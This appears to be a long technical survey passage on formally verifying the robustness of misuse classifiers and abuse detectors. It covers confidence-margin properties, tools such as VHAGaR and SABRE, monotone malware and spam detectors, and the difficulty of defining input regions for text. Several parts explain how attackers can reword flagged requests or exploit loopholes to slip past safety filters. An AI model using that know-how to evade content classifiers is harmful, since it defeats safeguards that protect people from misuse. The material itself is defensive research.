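For a misuse classifier with a threshold of 0.5, setting $\kappa = 0.9$ means no small change can flip the verdict on an input that scores above 0.9 or below 0.1. The line from $a$ to $b$ no longer rules out every useful classifier, because the verdict may change where confidence is low.

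*Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge* (2025) describes this property as allowing some non-robust behaviour, but only close to the decision boundary. However, closeness to the boundary does not guarantee low confidence, and a network that is highly confident right up to its boundary fails the property. *Logic Gate Neural Networks are Good for Verification* (2025) restates the definition for discrete inputs encoded as binary vectors, where numerical features may differ within a whole-number tolerance and categorical features must stay the same.

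In 2026 Athavale and a partly different group argued that the condition is too strict, because it can fail even for networks that seem secure. *Differential Zonotopes for Verifying Global Robustness of DNNs* introduces a symmetric version, in which the two verdicts have to agree only if both are confident:

$$\|x - x'\| \le \varepsilon,\ \ \mathrm{conf}(x) > \kappa \ \text{ and } \ \mathrm{conf}(x') > \kappa \ \Rightarrow\ \mathrm{class}(x) = \mathrm{class}(x')$$

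The paper justifies this by pointing to systems that send low-confidence predictions to a person or defer the decision. A misuse filter with a single threshold does neither. An attacker could reword a confidently flagged request until the classifier passed it with a score just below the threshold, and the symmetric property would still hold. The symmetric property therefore suits a filter only if a second check examines uncertain texts.

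Neither version works well if the allowed change is a one-word edit. The anthrax and yoghurt questions should get different verdicts, so the original condition holds only if the classifier is unsure about both, and the symmetric condition holds only if it is unsure about at least one. Both questions are easy, and a classifier ought to be confident about them.

### The smallest safe margin

A user of the confidence condition has to choose $\kappa$ in advance. Kabaha and Drachsler Cohen compute the lowest confidence at which robustness holds. They measure confidence by the margin between the network's raw score for a class $c$ and its highest score for any other class:

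$$C(x, c) = D(x)_c - \max_{c' \ne c} D(x)_{c'}$$

Here $D(x)_c$ is the network's score for class $c$. A network is $\delta$-globally robust for $c$ if no allowed change flips the verdict on any input with $C(x, c) \ge \delta$. The VHAGaR tool searches for the smallest such $\delta$.

In the toy classifier from the first section, with score $\sigma(2x_1 - x_2 + 0.5)$ and threshold 0.7, changing each input by up to 0.1 can change the sum inside the sigmoid by up to $0.2 + 0.1 = 0.3$. The smallest safe margin is therefore 0.3. The sum is about 0.85 at the threshold, so any input whose sum is above 1.15 (a score of 0.76) stays flagged. Inputs with scores between 0.7 and 0.76 have no such guarantee.

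This definition suits misuse classifiers in one respect, because it treats each class separately. Attackers want to turn a flagged text into one that passes, so a verifier can check only for flips in that direction and ignore flips from harmless to harmful.

VHAGaR considers every possible input, including meaningless noise. Kabaha and Drachsler Cohen write that a user could in theory restrict the property to meaningful inputs, but that this would require a formal description of those inputs, which generally does not exist. If a few nonsense inputs are fragile despite high confidence, they raise the confidence margin required for real inputs too.

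### Limiting how much the score can change

Another group of properties does not mention classes. It limits the change in the network's output $N$:

$$\text{for all } x, x': \quad \|x - x'\| \le \varepsilon \ \Rightarrow\ |N(x) - N(x')| \le \delta$$

A related version, Lipschitz continuity, makes the limit proportional to the distance, so that $|N(x) - N(x')| \le K\,\|x - x'\|$ for a fixed constant $K$. Boetius and Leue also formalise a version in which the network has an extra output class meaning "not robust here", and two close inputs must receive the same class only if neither is assigned to that extra class.

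Kabaha and Drachsler Cohen object that a limit on output change does not show whether the verdict changes. For a classifier with one score, a limit of $\delta$ does give a safe margin, since an input that scores more than $\delta$ above the threshold cannot fall below it. But that margin may be larger than necessary, because the biggest changes in score may occur at inputs far from the threshold.

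A one-word edit causes the same difficulty. If a classifier scores the anthrax question at 0.9 and the yoghurt question at 0.1, changing one word changes the score by 0.8. That classifier would violate any useful limit on the effect of one edit.

### Drawing inputs from a generative model

Fijalkow and Gupta (2019), in *Verification of Neural Networks*, tried to cover only realistic inputs. They used generative models, networks that turn a vector of random numbers $z$ into an image. For each class $c$ they trained a generator $G_c$ that produces images of that class, and required the classifier to recognise them:

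$$P_{z}\big(\text{for all } z': \ \|z - z'\| \le \varepsilon \ \Rightarrow\ \mathrm{class}(G_c(z')) = c\big) \ \ge\ 1 - \delta$$

The property holds if, for a random $z$, there is a probability of at least $1 - \delta$ that the classifier is right about every image the generator produces from vectors near $z$. Checking this involves drawing many values of $z$ and running a local verifier on each. About 10,000 samples are enough to estimate the probability to within roughly 0.01. The result is a statistical estimate, even though each local check can be a proof.

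Fijalkow and Gupta did not carry out that check. A single local query took from dozens of seconds to a few minutes, and even at 30 seconds each, 10,000 queries would take about three and a half days. They instead tested a weaker property, which requires only that the classifier recognise $G_c(z)$ itself. Eight classifiers of handwritten digits all scored above 99% on the usual test images, but between 92.8% and 97.7% on images from a generator trained with rotated, sheared and shifted digits. Some of those errors may be due to the generator. Five people looked at 100 digits from one of the generators and correctly identified 96. The other four were unrecognisable or looked like the wrong digit.

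For text, the generator would be a language model, so the local check would have to cover both the language model and the classifier. That is far beyond what verifiers can handle.

### Turning two runs into one query

A verifier can refute local robustness with one run of the network, because the verdict on $x_0$ is already known. Refuting a global property takes two runs, because a counterexample is a pair of inputs. Computer scientists call a property that relates several runs of a program a hyperproperty. Examples include global robustness, fairness, and monotonicity, which requires that raising a given input never moves the output in the wrong direction.

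Most verifiers accept only properties of a single run. The usual solution is self-composition, which places two copies of the network side by side and treats them as one network with twice as many inputs. Boetius and Leue add a small network before the copies and another after them, and build both by hand instead of training them. For a limit on output change, the construction works as follows:

1. The input to the whole construction is an ordinary box. It contains an input $x$ from the model's domain and a change $t$ whose entries all lie between $-\varepsilon$ and $\varepsilon$.
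2. The first added network outputs the pair $x$ and $x' = x + t$, and moves any value of $x'$ that has left the domain back to its edge.
3. One copy of the classifier computes $N(x)$ and the other computes $N(x')$.
4. The last network outputs $\delta - |N(x) - N(x')|$.

The global property holds exactly when the final number is at least 0 for every point in the box. An ordinary verifier can therefore check the property if it accepts networks with this branching structure, as α,β-CROWN does. The added networks need only operations that ReLU networks already contain, since $\max(a, b) = \mathrm{ReLU}(a - b) + b$ and $|a| = \max(a, -a)$. Boetius and Leue proved that the reduction is exact but ran no experiments.

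An exact query can still be hard to answer. Suppose the inputs to the earlier small network, with $h_1 = \mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 - x_2)$, $h_2 = \mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 + x_2 - 1)$ and $s = h_1 + h_2 - 0.5$, can now each be between 0 and 1, and we want to bound how much $s$ can change if each input changes by up to 0.1. Over this domain $s$ ranges from $-0.5$ to 0.5, so a verifier that bounds the two copies of the network separately can only conclude that their outputs differ by at most 1.

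It does better by following the difference between the copies through the network. The input to each ReLU changes by at most 0.2, and a ReLU never enlarges a change, so $s$ changes by at most 0.4. Splitting on the direction of those changes gives the exact answer:

- If both ReLU inputs rise, $s$ rises by at most the sum of the two rises. The changes in $x_2$ cancel in that sum, which leaves twice the change in $x_1$, or at most 0.2. The same holds in reverse if both fall.
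- If one rises and the other falls, their effects on $s$ work against each other, so $s$ again changes by at most 0.2.

Newer tools rely on this idea. *Differential Zonotopes* introduces TwoSafe, which tracks a zonotope for the difference alongside those for the two copies. *Branch and Bound for Relational Verification of Neural Networks* (Fukuda, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) presents SABRE, which uses branch-and-bound and splits on the sign of the difference at a chosen unit.

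### Results and costs

| Tool | Property | Networks tested | Data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extended Marabou (2024) | Confidence condition | Up to 50 neurons | Tables of personal records |
| VHAGaR (2024) | Smallest safe margin | 20 to 2,077 neurons | Small images |
| TwoSafe (2026) | Confidence condition, both versions | Up to 500 ReLUs in a wide network, or six layers of 50 | Sensor and physics data, among others |
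| SABRE (2026) | Limit on output change | 305 to 9,518 neurons | Aircraft control and small images |

The extended version of Marabou is the work of Athavale and colleagues. A verifier cannot ignore the final softmax when the property mentions confidence, so they replaced it with an approximation built from the sigmoid, which they in turn replaced with 35 straight segments. For $n$ classes and a sigmoid error of at most $e$, the approximate confidence is too low by at most

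$$\frac{n-2}{(\sqrt{n-1}+1)^2} + 2e$$

With $e = 0.005$, the error bound is 0.01 for two classes, so a guarantee at $\kappa = 0.75$ requires a proof at 0.74 on the approximate network. For ten classes the bound is 0.51, which is too large to be useful. A misuse classifier with one harmful class and one harmless class has the smaller bound.

On a network that predicts credit risk, the tool found counterexamples for $\kappa$ below 0.7 and proved robustness above 0.75. On three other networks it proved robustness for every $\kappa$ above 0.5, in 50 seconds or less. Those proofs are less impressive than they look. One of the three networks predicts whether a person earns more than $50,000, and with two classes the confidence is never below 0.5, so a proof just above that value is nearly a proof of the naive property. A network can satisfy that property only if small changes to numerical features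 almost never change its predicted class, so this network may be robust largely because it makes little use of those features.

Fairness proofs could be far slower. For a network that predicts reoffending, the tool took 26 seconds to find two similar people of different ethnicity who got different predictions, one of them with confidence above 0.99. Proving that no such pair exists with confidence above 0.999 took almost three hours.

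VHAGaR encodes two copies of the network as a mixed-integer program and returns a lower and an upper limit on the smallest safe margin. With three hours per query, the average gap between the limits was 1.9, compared with 154.7 for Marabou, and VHAGaR was 130.6 times faster. The gaps appear to be in units of raw score, and the largest margin the networks could produce ranged from 3.3 to 147. In every reported comparison, Marabou's upper limit exceeded the largest possible margin, so it gave no guarantee. Kabaha and Drachsler Cohen adapted Marabou to this task by adding a binary search, and the 154.7 gap mainly shows that this adaptation failed.

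VHAGaR's guarantees often cover few real images. On average, its upper limit was 0.9 times the highest margin of any image in the dataset, so the guarantee covered only the images that the network classified most confidently. For the largest network and a rotation of 10 degrees, the safe margin was 79% of the possible maximum, but no image in the dataset exceeded 42%, so the guarantee, though true, applied to none of them. Results were better for changes of up to 0.05 in every pixel. The safe margin was then 25% of the maximum, and VHAGaR found it in about five minutes.

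Testing can greatly underestimate the margin. In the same experiments, Kabaha and Drachsler Cohen estimated it by searching 70,000 dataset images for the most confident one that an allowed change could flip. VHAGaR's lower bounds, each of which corresponds to an actual fragile input, were 9.2 times as high as that estimate.

Fukuda and colleagues ran SABRE on 817 problems, with time limits of seven minutes to two hours each. RaVeN, an earlier tool that computes bounds without splitting, solved 115. SABRE solved another 204, bringing the total to 39%. Splitting on individual ReLUs, as ordinary branch-and-bound does, solved at most 98 more than RaVeN, although it did better than SABRE on one of the two sets of colour images. SABRE is sound, but it is incomplete because fixing the direction of a difference does not make a ReLU linear.

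SABRE's tests covered less of the input space than the size of its networks suggests. For images, both members of each pair had to stay within 12/256 of one chosen picture at every pixel. Only the aircraft-control problems used the wider input ranges of the original benchmark. None of the four tools has been tested on text, and their largest network has fewer than 10,000 neurons.

### A specification that a useless filter cannot meet

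A classifier that flags everything satisfies every robustness property above except the one based on generative models, because its score and verdict never change. It also meets the first section's requirement to flag every text in a set $H$ of harmful texts, so a valid proof of both properties does not show that a classifier is useful.

The specification also has to constrain a set $B$ of benign texts:

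$$\text{for all } x \in H: \ f(x) > \tau \qquad \text{and} \qquad \text{for all } x \in B: \ f(x) \le \tau$$

No constant classifier satisfies both halves. Fijalkow and Gupta's property excludes constant classifiers in the same way, because it requires the right answer for each class, not just agreement between neighbouring inputs.

The two sets must not overlap, or no classifier can meet the specification. Overlap is harder to avoid as the sets grow. A large region around the anthrax question could easily include the yoghurt question. But if $B$ is too small, a filter can meet the specification by allowing only the texts in $B$, which is hardly better than blocking everything.

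The two halves need different kinds of evidence. A worst-case proof is valuable for $H$ because attackers search for the one harmful text that gets through. For benign texts, a false-positive rate measured on real traffic is usually good enough, since ordinary users are not searching for harmless questions that the filter wrongly blocks. Measuring the rate also avoids having to define every benign text in advance.

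## Global properties proved for spam and cryptojacking classifiers

Chen, Liao and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Security Classifiers with Verified Global Robustness Properties*, trained three detectors of online abuse and proved that they satisfy certain properties on every possible input. They measured accuracy only by ordinary testing. One detector detects cryptojacking, in which a website uses its visitors' computers to mine cryptocurrency without asking. Another detects Twitter accounts that post spam, and the third detects spam links in tweets. Each takes a short list of numeric features as input, such as an account's age or number of followers, rather than text. The cryptojacking detector uses 7 features, the account detector 15 and the link detector 25.

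### Pricing an evasion

Chen and colleagues first considered how hard it would be for an attacker to change each feature. They call a feature low-cost if changing it takes no real time, effort or money, and high-cost otherwise. For example, a spammer can rewrite a profile description in seconds, but has to buy followers or wait for them.

The researchers could look up the price of some features. In 6,125 underground forum posts selling Twitter accounts, those with usernames of at most four characters cost $1,598 on average, compared with $298 for those listed with longer names. The researchers therefore treated username length as low-cost only from five characters upwards. They counted 8 of the 15 account features as low-cost, 4 of the 25 link features, and 1 of the 7 website features. The low-cost website feature records whether a site uses a hash function from a fixed list, which an attacker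 can evade by renaming the function.

### The properties and the evasions they rule out

Write $F(x)$ for the score before the final sigmoid, so that the detector flags $x$ when $F(x) \ge 0$. Monotonicity in a feature $j$ requires

$$\text{for all } x, x': \quad x_j \le x'_j \ \text{ and } \ x_i = x'_i \text{ for } i \ne j \ \Rightarrow\ F(x) \le F(x')$$

If a website starts more parallel threads and nothing else changes, its cryptojacking score must not fall. If an account gains followers and nothing else changes, its spam score must not rise, because more followers make an account less suspicious. To lower the score through that feature, a spammer has to pay for more followers.

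Stability lets the attacker replace one feature's value with any other, and limits the effect on the score to a constant $c$:

$$\text{for all } x, x': \quad x_i = x'_i \text{ for } i \ne j \ \Rightarrow\ |F(x) - F(x')| \le c$$

The high-confidence property concerns a set $J$ of low-cost features. If the detector is confident that an input is malicious, changing those features must not get the input through:

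$$x_i = x'_i \text{ for } i \notin J \ \text{ and } \ \sigma(F(x)) \ge \delta \ \Rightarrow\ F(x') \ge 0$$

With $\delta = 0.98$, as in all three detectors, the property protects inputs whose score $F(x)$ is at least $\ln 49$, or about 3.9. In training, Chen and colleagues aim for a stronger condition, that changing the features in $J$ never lowers the score by more than 3.9. Unlike the confidence condition of Athavale and colleagues, the high-confidence property protects only flagged inputs and does not limit the size of a change.

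Redundancy extends this to several groups of low-cost features, $J_1, \dots, J_M$. As long as the attacker leaves at least one whole group untouched, a confident flag must survive:

$$x_i = x'_i \text{ outside } J_1 \cup \dots \cup J_M, \quad x = x' \text{ on some } J_m, \quad \sigma(F(x)) \ge \delta \ \Rightarrow\ F(x') \ge 0$$

The small-neighbourhood property lets every feature change at once, but only slightly. With $s_i$ as the standard deviation of feature $i$, it requires

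$$\max_i \frac{|x_i - x'_i|}{s_i} \le \varepsilon \ \Rightarrow\ |F(x) - F(x')| \le c\,\varepsilon$$

A detector can satisfy all of these properties and still give different verdicts to different inputs. Stability and the small-neighbourhood property limit the score rather than the verdict, and the high-confidence and redundancy properties hold the high-cost features fixed.

The properties still leave room for evasion. For accounts, the high-confidence property covers a change to any one low-cost feature, but not to several at once. The redundancy property groups the eight low-cost features into four pairs and guarantees only that an attacker has to change features from at least two pairs, which the attacker can do using low-cost features alone. The stability constant for accounts is 8, so one change could lower an account's score from 7.9 (a spam probability of 0.9996) to below zero without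 violating stability.

Monotonicity also has a loophole when a feature is a ratio. It requires that the account detector's score not fall when the share of tweets containing links rises. But a spammer can lower that share by posting ordinary tweets, and the score can then fall without violating the property.

### A model made of rules

The detectors are logic ensembles, which are lists of if-then rules. Each rule has a value $R_k$, and the score is the sum of the values of the rules whose conditions are all true. In the paper's two-feature example, one rule adds $-1.99$ to the score if a website does not use WebAssembly (a format for running fast code in a browser) and has fewer than 1.5 web workers (background threads). Any decision tree is a logic ensemble with one rule for each leaf.

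This structure makes an exact proof possible because the score depends only on which conditions are true. There are infinitely many inputs but finitely many combinations of conditions. The verifier gives each condition a variable $p_i$ and each rule a variable $l_k$, all of which must be 0 or 1. For a rule with two conditions, the standard encoding is

$$l \le p_1, \qquad l \le p_2, \qquad l \ge p_1 + p_2 - 1$$

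which makes $l$ equal 1 exactly when both conditions hold. Further constraints exclude impossible combinations. A website with fewer than 2 workers also has fewer than 5, for example, so the first variable cannot be 1 while the second is 0.

For the second input of the pair, the verifier creates another set of variables, $p'_i$ and $l'_k$, and makes the two sets agree on features that the property holds fixed. It then adds the violation. For monotonicity, this is

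$$\sum_k l_k R_k > \sum_k l'_k R_k$$

where the second input has the larger value of the monotone feature. The result is an integer linear program, which Chen and colleagues give to Gurobi. Any solution describes a violating pair.

### Training against counterexamples

A tool such as VHAGaR, by Kabaha and Drachsler Cohen, measures the robustness of a finished network. Chen and colleagues instead use each failed proof to change the model, a method called counterexample-guided inductive synthesis. Their cryptojacking example requires the score not to fall as the number of web workers rises:

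1. The verifier finds two websites that both use WebAssembly, one with one worker and the other with three. The first gets the higher score, which violates monotonicity.
2. The first website makes true only a rule worth $R_1$, and the second only a rule worth $R_2$. The pair therefore becomes the constraint $R_1 \le R_2$.
3. The training program adjusts the model for one pass through the data, subject to that constraint.
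4. The verifier checks the new model. In this example it finds no violating pair, so training stops.

Gradient descent needs smooth functions, so step 3 temporarily replaces each hard condition with a steep sigmoid. After each update, the program moves the rule values to the nearest ones that satisfy the constraints. For instance, if an update gave $R_1 = 1.2$ and $R_2 = 0.7$, both would become 0.95. The program then restores the hard conditions, so the proof applies to the model that will run.

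One round is often not enough, because training can also move the thresholds inside the rules. In a second example, changing the share of an account's tweets that contain links moves the score by 1.31, above the limit of 1, and the model still fails the check after one repair. The algorithm keeps the constraints from every round and reports failure if they contradict each other.

XGBoost, a standard tool for building classifiers from many decision trees, adds one tree at a time to improve accuracy, and each time the loop above repairs any violations before XGBoost adds the next one. Chen and colleagues added between 4 and 10 trees. The median training time was 25 minutes for the website classifier, 29 hours for accounts and three days for links, compared with about a minute for an ordinary XGBoost model.

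### What the proofs cost in accuracy

Each cell gives the percentage of malicious test inputs that the detector caught, followed by the percentage of benign ones that it wrongly flagged.

| Property enforced | Cryptojacking | Spam accounts | Spam links |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (XGBoost) | 100 / 0.3 | 87.0 / 2.3 | 99.0 / 1.5 |
| Monotonicity | 100 / 0.3 | 83.2 / 3.2 | 96.3 / 3.5 |
| Stability | 100 / 0.3 | 86.0 / 2.1 | 92.9 / 3.3 |
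| High confidence | 100 / 0.3 | 86.1 / 2.6 | 97.6 / 5.4 |
| Redundancy | not specified | 85.5 / 3.2 | not specified |
| Small neighbourhood | 100 / 0.3 | 83.9 / 2.5 | 97.1 / 2.8 |
| All specified properties | 100 / 3.2 | 81.6 / 2.4 | not reported |

With all five properties, the account detector missed 18.4% of spam, compared with 13.0% for XGBoost, and wrongly flagged 0.1 percentage points more benign accounts. Chen and colleagues call this loss of performance modest. False positives rose more for two other detectors, increasing tenfold for the cryptojacking detector with four properties and more than threefold for the link detector with the high-confidence property alone.

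A link detector with the high-confidence property caught 97.6% of spam links, compared with 79.9% for a detector of the same size that discarded the features attackers can change and used only high-cost ones. For monotonicity alone, an existing option in XGBoost worked better than the new method, catching 86.7% of spam accounts with 2.7% false positives.

The proof of the high-confidence property for cryptojacking detectors is vacuous. The stability constant is 0.1 for each of the seven features, so the scores of any two websites differ by at most 0.7. A stable detector that passes at least one website therefore never scores another above 0.7, which corresponds to a probability of 0.67. The high-confidence property applies only at probabilities of 0.98 or higher, so it holds for every such detector but protects no websites.

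### Later detectors that are monotone by design

Research since 2021 has concentrated on monotonicity, mostly for malware. An attacker can easily add harmless code to a malicious program, but removing code may break it. *Certifiably robust malware detectors by design* (Gimenez, Sivaprasad and Fritz, 2025) shows that a detector resists an attacker's changes if those changes can only raise the features and the score never falls when the features rise. Ratios and histograms fail the first condition because an attacker can lower their values by adding content. For example, a spammer can reduce the share of tweets containing links by posting more tweets without them. The paper also proves a converse, that every robust detector can be rewritten as a monotone one. This result is of limited use because the detector's own verdict can serve as the new feature.

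Gimenez and colleagues chose 40 features of Windows programs that are hard to lower without the source code. They measured accuracy by the area under the ROC curve, which is the probability that a detector scores a random malicious program above a random harmless one. Making a tree-based detector monotone reduced this probability from 92.3% to 76.2%. The monotone version withstood all eight attacks in their tests, but the ordinary version on the same features withstood them for 99% of the malware. Unlike the tests, the proof also covers attacks that nobody tried, provided the attacker cannot lower the features.

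Herzog, McFadden and Cavallaro (2026), in *More Is Never Less*, remove the need for a solver. Their detector, MalSets, reads an Android app as a set $S$ of short strings, such as the names of permissions and functions. A text encoder turns each string into a vector, a small network turns that vector into numbers $\phi_j(s)$, and the score is

$$f(S) = b + \sum_j w_j \max_{s \in S} \phi_j(s), \qquad w_j \ge 0$$

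Adding a string can raise a maximum or leave it unchanged, and no weight is negative, so the score cannot fall. This argument holds for a network of any size and for strings absent from training. Herzog and colleagues attacked the detectors by adding up to 100 pieces of harmless code to each malicious app, choosing the pieces with full knowledge of the model. MalSets lost no detections, while a version without the limit on $w_j$ lost 96.5% of its detections on average.

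The limit reduced the F1 score, which combines precision and the share of malware caught, from 48.1% to 38.4%. A monotone detector cannot use any feature as evidence that an app is harmless, which makes harmless apps harder to clear. It also does not protect against an attacker who removes malicious features.

### Should adding text ever lower the harm score?

The corresponding requirement for a misuse classifier would be that adding text never lowers the harm score. In *Non-Negative Networks Against Adversarial Attacks*, Fleshman, Raff and colleagues (2018) tried this with a spam filter on two collections of real email. The filter checks which of 10,000 common words a message contains and adds up their weights. An attacker who knew the weights could get every spam message past the ordinary filter by adding seven innocent words in one collection and four in the other. When Fleshman and colleagues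 banned negative weights, adding words never got a spam message past the filter.

On the first collection, accuracy fell from 96.5% to 82.6%, and the filter missed 18% of spam, up from 0.7%. On the second, accuracy fell from 99.7% to 93.6%. Spammers could still replace the words that the filter treated as evidence of spam.

A filter that only counts words ignores context anyway. For a classifier that understands sentences, the requirement is often wrong:

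| Text | The same text with words added |
|---|---|
| Put metal in the microwave | Never put metal in the microwave |
| How do I blow up a building | How do I blow up a photo of a building |
| I will burn it all down | "I will burn it all down," says the villain in act two |

The sentences on the right are harmless and should score lower than those on the left, but a monotone classifier must score them at least as high. If it flags a sentence on the left, it must also flag the corresponding sentence on the right.

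The added words can be unrelated to the original request. "How kind! Please do tell Sam that I can blow the balloons up in a minute, outside the building" contains every word of "How do I blow up a building" in the same order, so a monotone classifier that flags the question must also flag this text. Almost any long document contains the words of some short harmful request in order, so a monotone classifier that flags such requests would have to flag most books.

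Allowing only whole sentences to be added avoids that result. A classifier could score each sentence separately and keep the highest score, much as MalSets does with strings. Adding a sentence could then never lower the score, however complex the sentence-scoring model. But the classifier would flag "Put metal in the microwave" even after "Here is what you should never do", and an attacker could spread a request over several sentences that each look harmless.

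Sharma and colleagues' output classifier already has a limited property of this kind, because it cuts the answer off at the first flag and later text cannot undo the cutoff. This property does not protect against misleading text that comes earlier.

*Monotonicity as an Architectural Bias for Robust Language Models* (Cooper, Nadali and colleagues, 2026) imposes monotonicity only on a Transformer's feed-forward layers, which process each token's vector separately. It leaves attention unconstrained so that words such as "not" can still reverse a meaning. In tests on a small model that summarises text, the success rate of attacks fell from about 69% to 19%. Because attention is unconstrained, Cooper and colleagues do not claim that the whole model is monotone, and the result is not a proof about its output.

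The high-confidence and redundancy properties of Chen and colleagues depend on high-cost features, which are hard to find in text. A spammer has to pay for followers, but anyone can replace any word of a prompt for free. If every feature is low-cost, the set $J$ in the high-confidence property contains all of them. The property then requires a classifier that confidently flags any one text to flag every text. To avoid this, a specification would have to hold fixed whatever the attacker needs to preserve. In a harmful request, that is the meaning, which no one can yet write down as a feature.

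## Why text has no natural input region

A verifier can check only a set of inputs that someone has described exactly. The operator of a misuse classifier would want to check a set such as "every way of asking how to culture anthrax", but nobody has an exact description of it. This is a bigger obstacle than the number of possible texts, though a less obvious one.

### The number of texts

For a vocabulary $V$ and a maximum length of $K$ tokens, von Strauss (2025), in *Transformer Injectivity & Geometric Robustness*, gives the number of possible prompts as

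$$|S| = \sum_{k=1}^{K} |V|^k$$

A vocabulary of 50,000 tokens and a maximum length of 100 tokens allow about $10^{470}$ texts. At a million texts per second, testing every three-token text would take about four years, and testing every four-token text would take about 200,000 years. A vocabulary of about 128,000 tokens, like that of the open model Llama-3.1-8B, raises the total to about $10^{511}$.

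Yet there are far more possible images than that. A small colour picture has 3,072 pixel values, each at one of 256 levels, which makes about $10^{7398}$ possible pictures. Verifiers can routinely cover a box containing an enormous number of them because pixel levels have an order. Level 101 is slightly brighter than level 100, so a verifier can let each value vary continuously between two limits and bound the network's output once for every picture in the box.

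Token numbers are arbitrary labels. Token 5,001 is not a slightly stronger version of token 5,000, and an interval of token numbers contains unrelated words. To define a region around a text, someone first has to decide which texts count as close to it.

### Distance does not follow meaning

The simplest distance between two texts counts the words you have to insert, delete or replace to turn one into the other. "The movie was not good" and "the movie was bad" are each one edit away from "the movie was good", though both reverse its meaning. *The King is Naked* (La Malfa and Kwiatkowska, 2021) gives "an enjoyable thriller" as another way to express the original opinion, but it shares no words with the original and is four edits away. Any radius large enough to include this paraphrase therefore includes both reversals, and excluding them requires a radius below one, which also excludes every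 rewording.

Measuring distance between embeddings does not give text a natural input region. A model learns a word's embedding largely from the contexts in which the word appears, and "good" and "bad" appear in much the same contexts. La Malfa and Kwiatkowska note that the embeddings of such pairs are often close together.

La Malfa, Wu and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing Robustness of Text Classification through Maximal Safe Radius Computation*, measured how far a text's embedding lies from the nearest point where the classifier changes its verdict. For some film reviews, their guaranteed lower limit on this distance exceeded the width of the embedding space, so replacing the chosen word with any other, whether a synonym, an antonym or nonsense, could not change the verdict. This is a good result for a long review, where one word rarely determines the sentiment, but it would be a serious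 fault for "the movie was good", because the classifier would give the same verdict if "good" were replaced with "bad". The radius alone does not show whether the classifier is robust or is ignoring a word that matters.

Some researchers define the region by listing the synonyms that may replace each word, rather than as a ball. Such lists exclude most reversals of meaning, but they also exclude any paraphrase that changes the sentence's structure.

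### Disputed labels

A specification also needs the right answer for every text in the set. Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues (2020) had to decide on right answers when they wrote the test cases for hate-speech detectors in *HateCheck*. They listed 59 abilities to test, based on earlier research and interviews with 21 employees of organisations that work on online hate, and kept 29. They dropped those that required context beyond a single English text and those on which their sources disagreed about what counts as hateful. Humour, for example, was dropped after an interviewee called it "a value judgment thing".

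Five annotators labelled each of 3,901 cases, and at least four agreed with the intended label on 99.4% of them. This is weak evidence of how far people agree on hateful content in general, because Röttger and colleagues had chosen cases with clear answers. A verifier could use these labels, but the resulting specification would not cover disputed cases.

Many labels also depend on the definition being used. HateCheck treats "Death to all capitalists" as non-hateful because capitalists are not a protected group, but a policy against violent threats might well forbid it. Anthropic's decision to let users search for software vulnerabilities changed the correct label for a whole category of requests. Language matters too. *Multilingual HateCheck* (2022), which covers ten languages, leaves out the tests for reclaimed slurs and for harmless words that look like slurs, because most of the languages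 have no direct equivalents.

The context that determines whether a question is misuse may lie entirely outside the text. A toxicologist and a poisoner can send identically worded questions about a toxin. A classifier that receives only the question must treat them alike, so if the right answer depends on who is asking, it cannot be right about both.

Even if people agreed on every label, a computational problem would remain. *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (2025) shows that, under standard cryptographic assumptions, filters outside a language model face computational barriers to blocking harmful prompts and harmful answers in general. This result does not rule out a proof about one classifier on one exactly defined set of texts.

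### The embedding gap

Regions of vectors have the continuous geometry that texts lack, but using them creates the embedding gap. In *NLP Verification*, Casadio, Dinkar and colleagues (2024) use this term to mean that the function $E$, which turns each sentence into a vector, has no inverse at some points because no sentence maps to them. They also use it for any distortion $E$ introduces, such as placing sentences with different meanings close together.

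There are finitely many texts up to a given length, so their vectors take up no volume. If a point is picked at random from a box, the probability that any text has exactly that vector is zero. This remains true for texts of any length, because prompts still reach only a countable set of points, as Mishra, Khashabi and Liu (2026) point out in *Steered LLM Activations are Non-Surjective*. They call everything else a hole.

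An UNSAT answer from the verifier covers every text whose vector lies inside the region, even if the region also contains points that correspond to no text. But a SAT answer may rest on one of those points.

La Malfa and Kwiatkowska make the same distinction for balls around word vectors. Robustness at every vector in a ball implies robustness for every word in it, but the converse is false. A small patch of failing vectors that contains no word can stop a verifier from proving that a larger region is robust, even if every word in that region is safe.

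Still, a counterexample can matter even if no text has exactly its coordinates. The score changes continuously, so a point clearly below the threshold is surrounded by other failing points. Any harmful text whose vector is among them will get past the classifier. The volume argument rules out a text at the exact point but not one nearby, so it does not show whether such a harmful text exists.

UNSAT answers have a different weakness. Nobody can easily see which sentences a region contains. Casadio and colleagues consider a region around the sentence "i really like too chat to a human. are you one?", meant for questions about whether the user is talking to a machine. When they asked the language model Vicuna to rephrase the sentence, one result was "Do you take pleasure in having a conversation with someone?", which is a different question. If that result's vector fell inside the region, a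 successful proof would guarantee that the classifier misclassifies it.

A region can also contain hardly any sentences other than those used to define it. A proof about such a region is valid but offers almost no protection. Researchers have since measured how often such regions occur.

### Why recovering a prompt does not decode a counterexample

A result from 2025 seems to remove half of the problem. Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible*, prove that a standard Transformer language model almost surely gives different prompts different vectors at the last token. In symbols, with $r(s)$ as the last-token vector for prompt $s$,

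$$s \ne s' \ \Rightarrow\ r(s) \ne r(s')$$

A function with this property is injective. The proof covers decoder-only models, in which each token's vector depends only on that token and earlier ones, and it assumes smooth components such as GELU. It has four steps:

1. Fix two different prompts. The squared distance between their vectors is a smooth function of the model's weights, of a kind that is either zero for all weights or zero only on a set of weights with no volume.
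2. For some choice of weights the two vectors differ, which rules out the first possibility.
3. Developers draw the initial weights at random from a continuous distribution, so the probability of landing on the exceptional set is zero.
4. Gradient descent cannot squeeze a spread-out distribution of weights into a set with no volume, so the probability is still zero after training.

There are finitely many pairs of prompts up to a given length, so the result holds for all of them at once. Nikolaou and colleagues tested 100,000 prompts, which make about five billion pairs, and found no two prompts with the same vector.

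The SIPIT algorithm recovers a prompt from the vectors at one layer. Starting at the first position, it tries candidate tokens until one reproduces the observed vector, then keeps that token and moves to the next position. This takes at most $T|V|$ trials for a prompt of $T$ tokens, while a search through whole prompts could take $|V|^T$. On 100 prompts of 20 tokens each, SIPIT recovered every token from the vectors of GPT-2, a small language model, in an average of 28 seconds per prompt.

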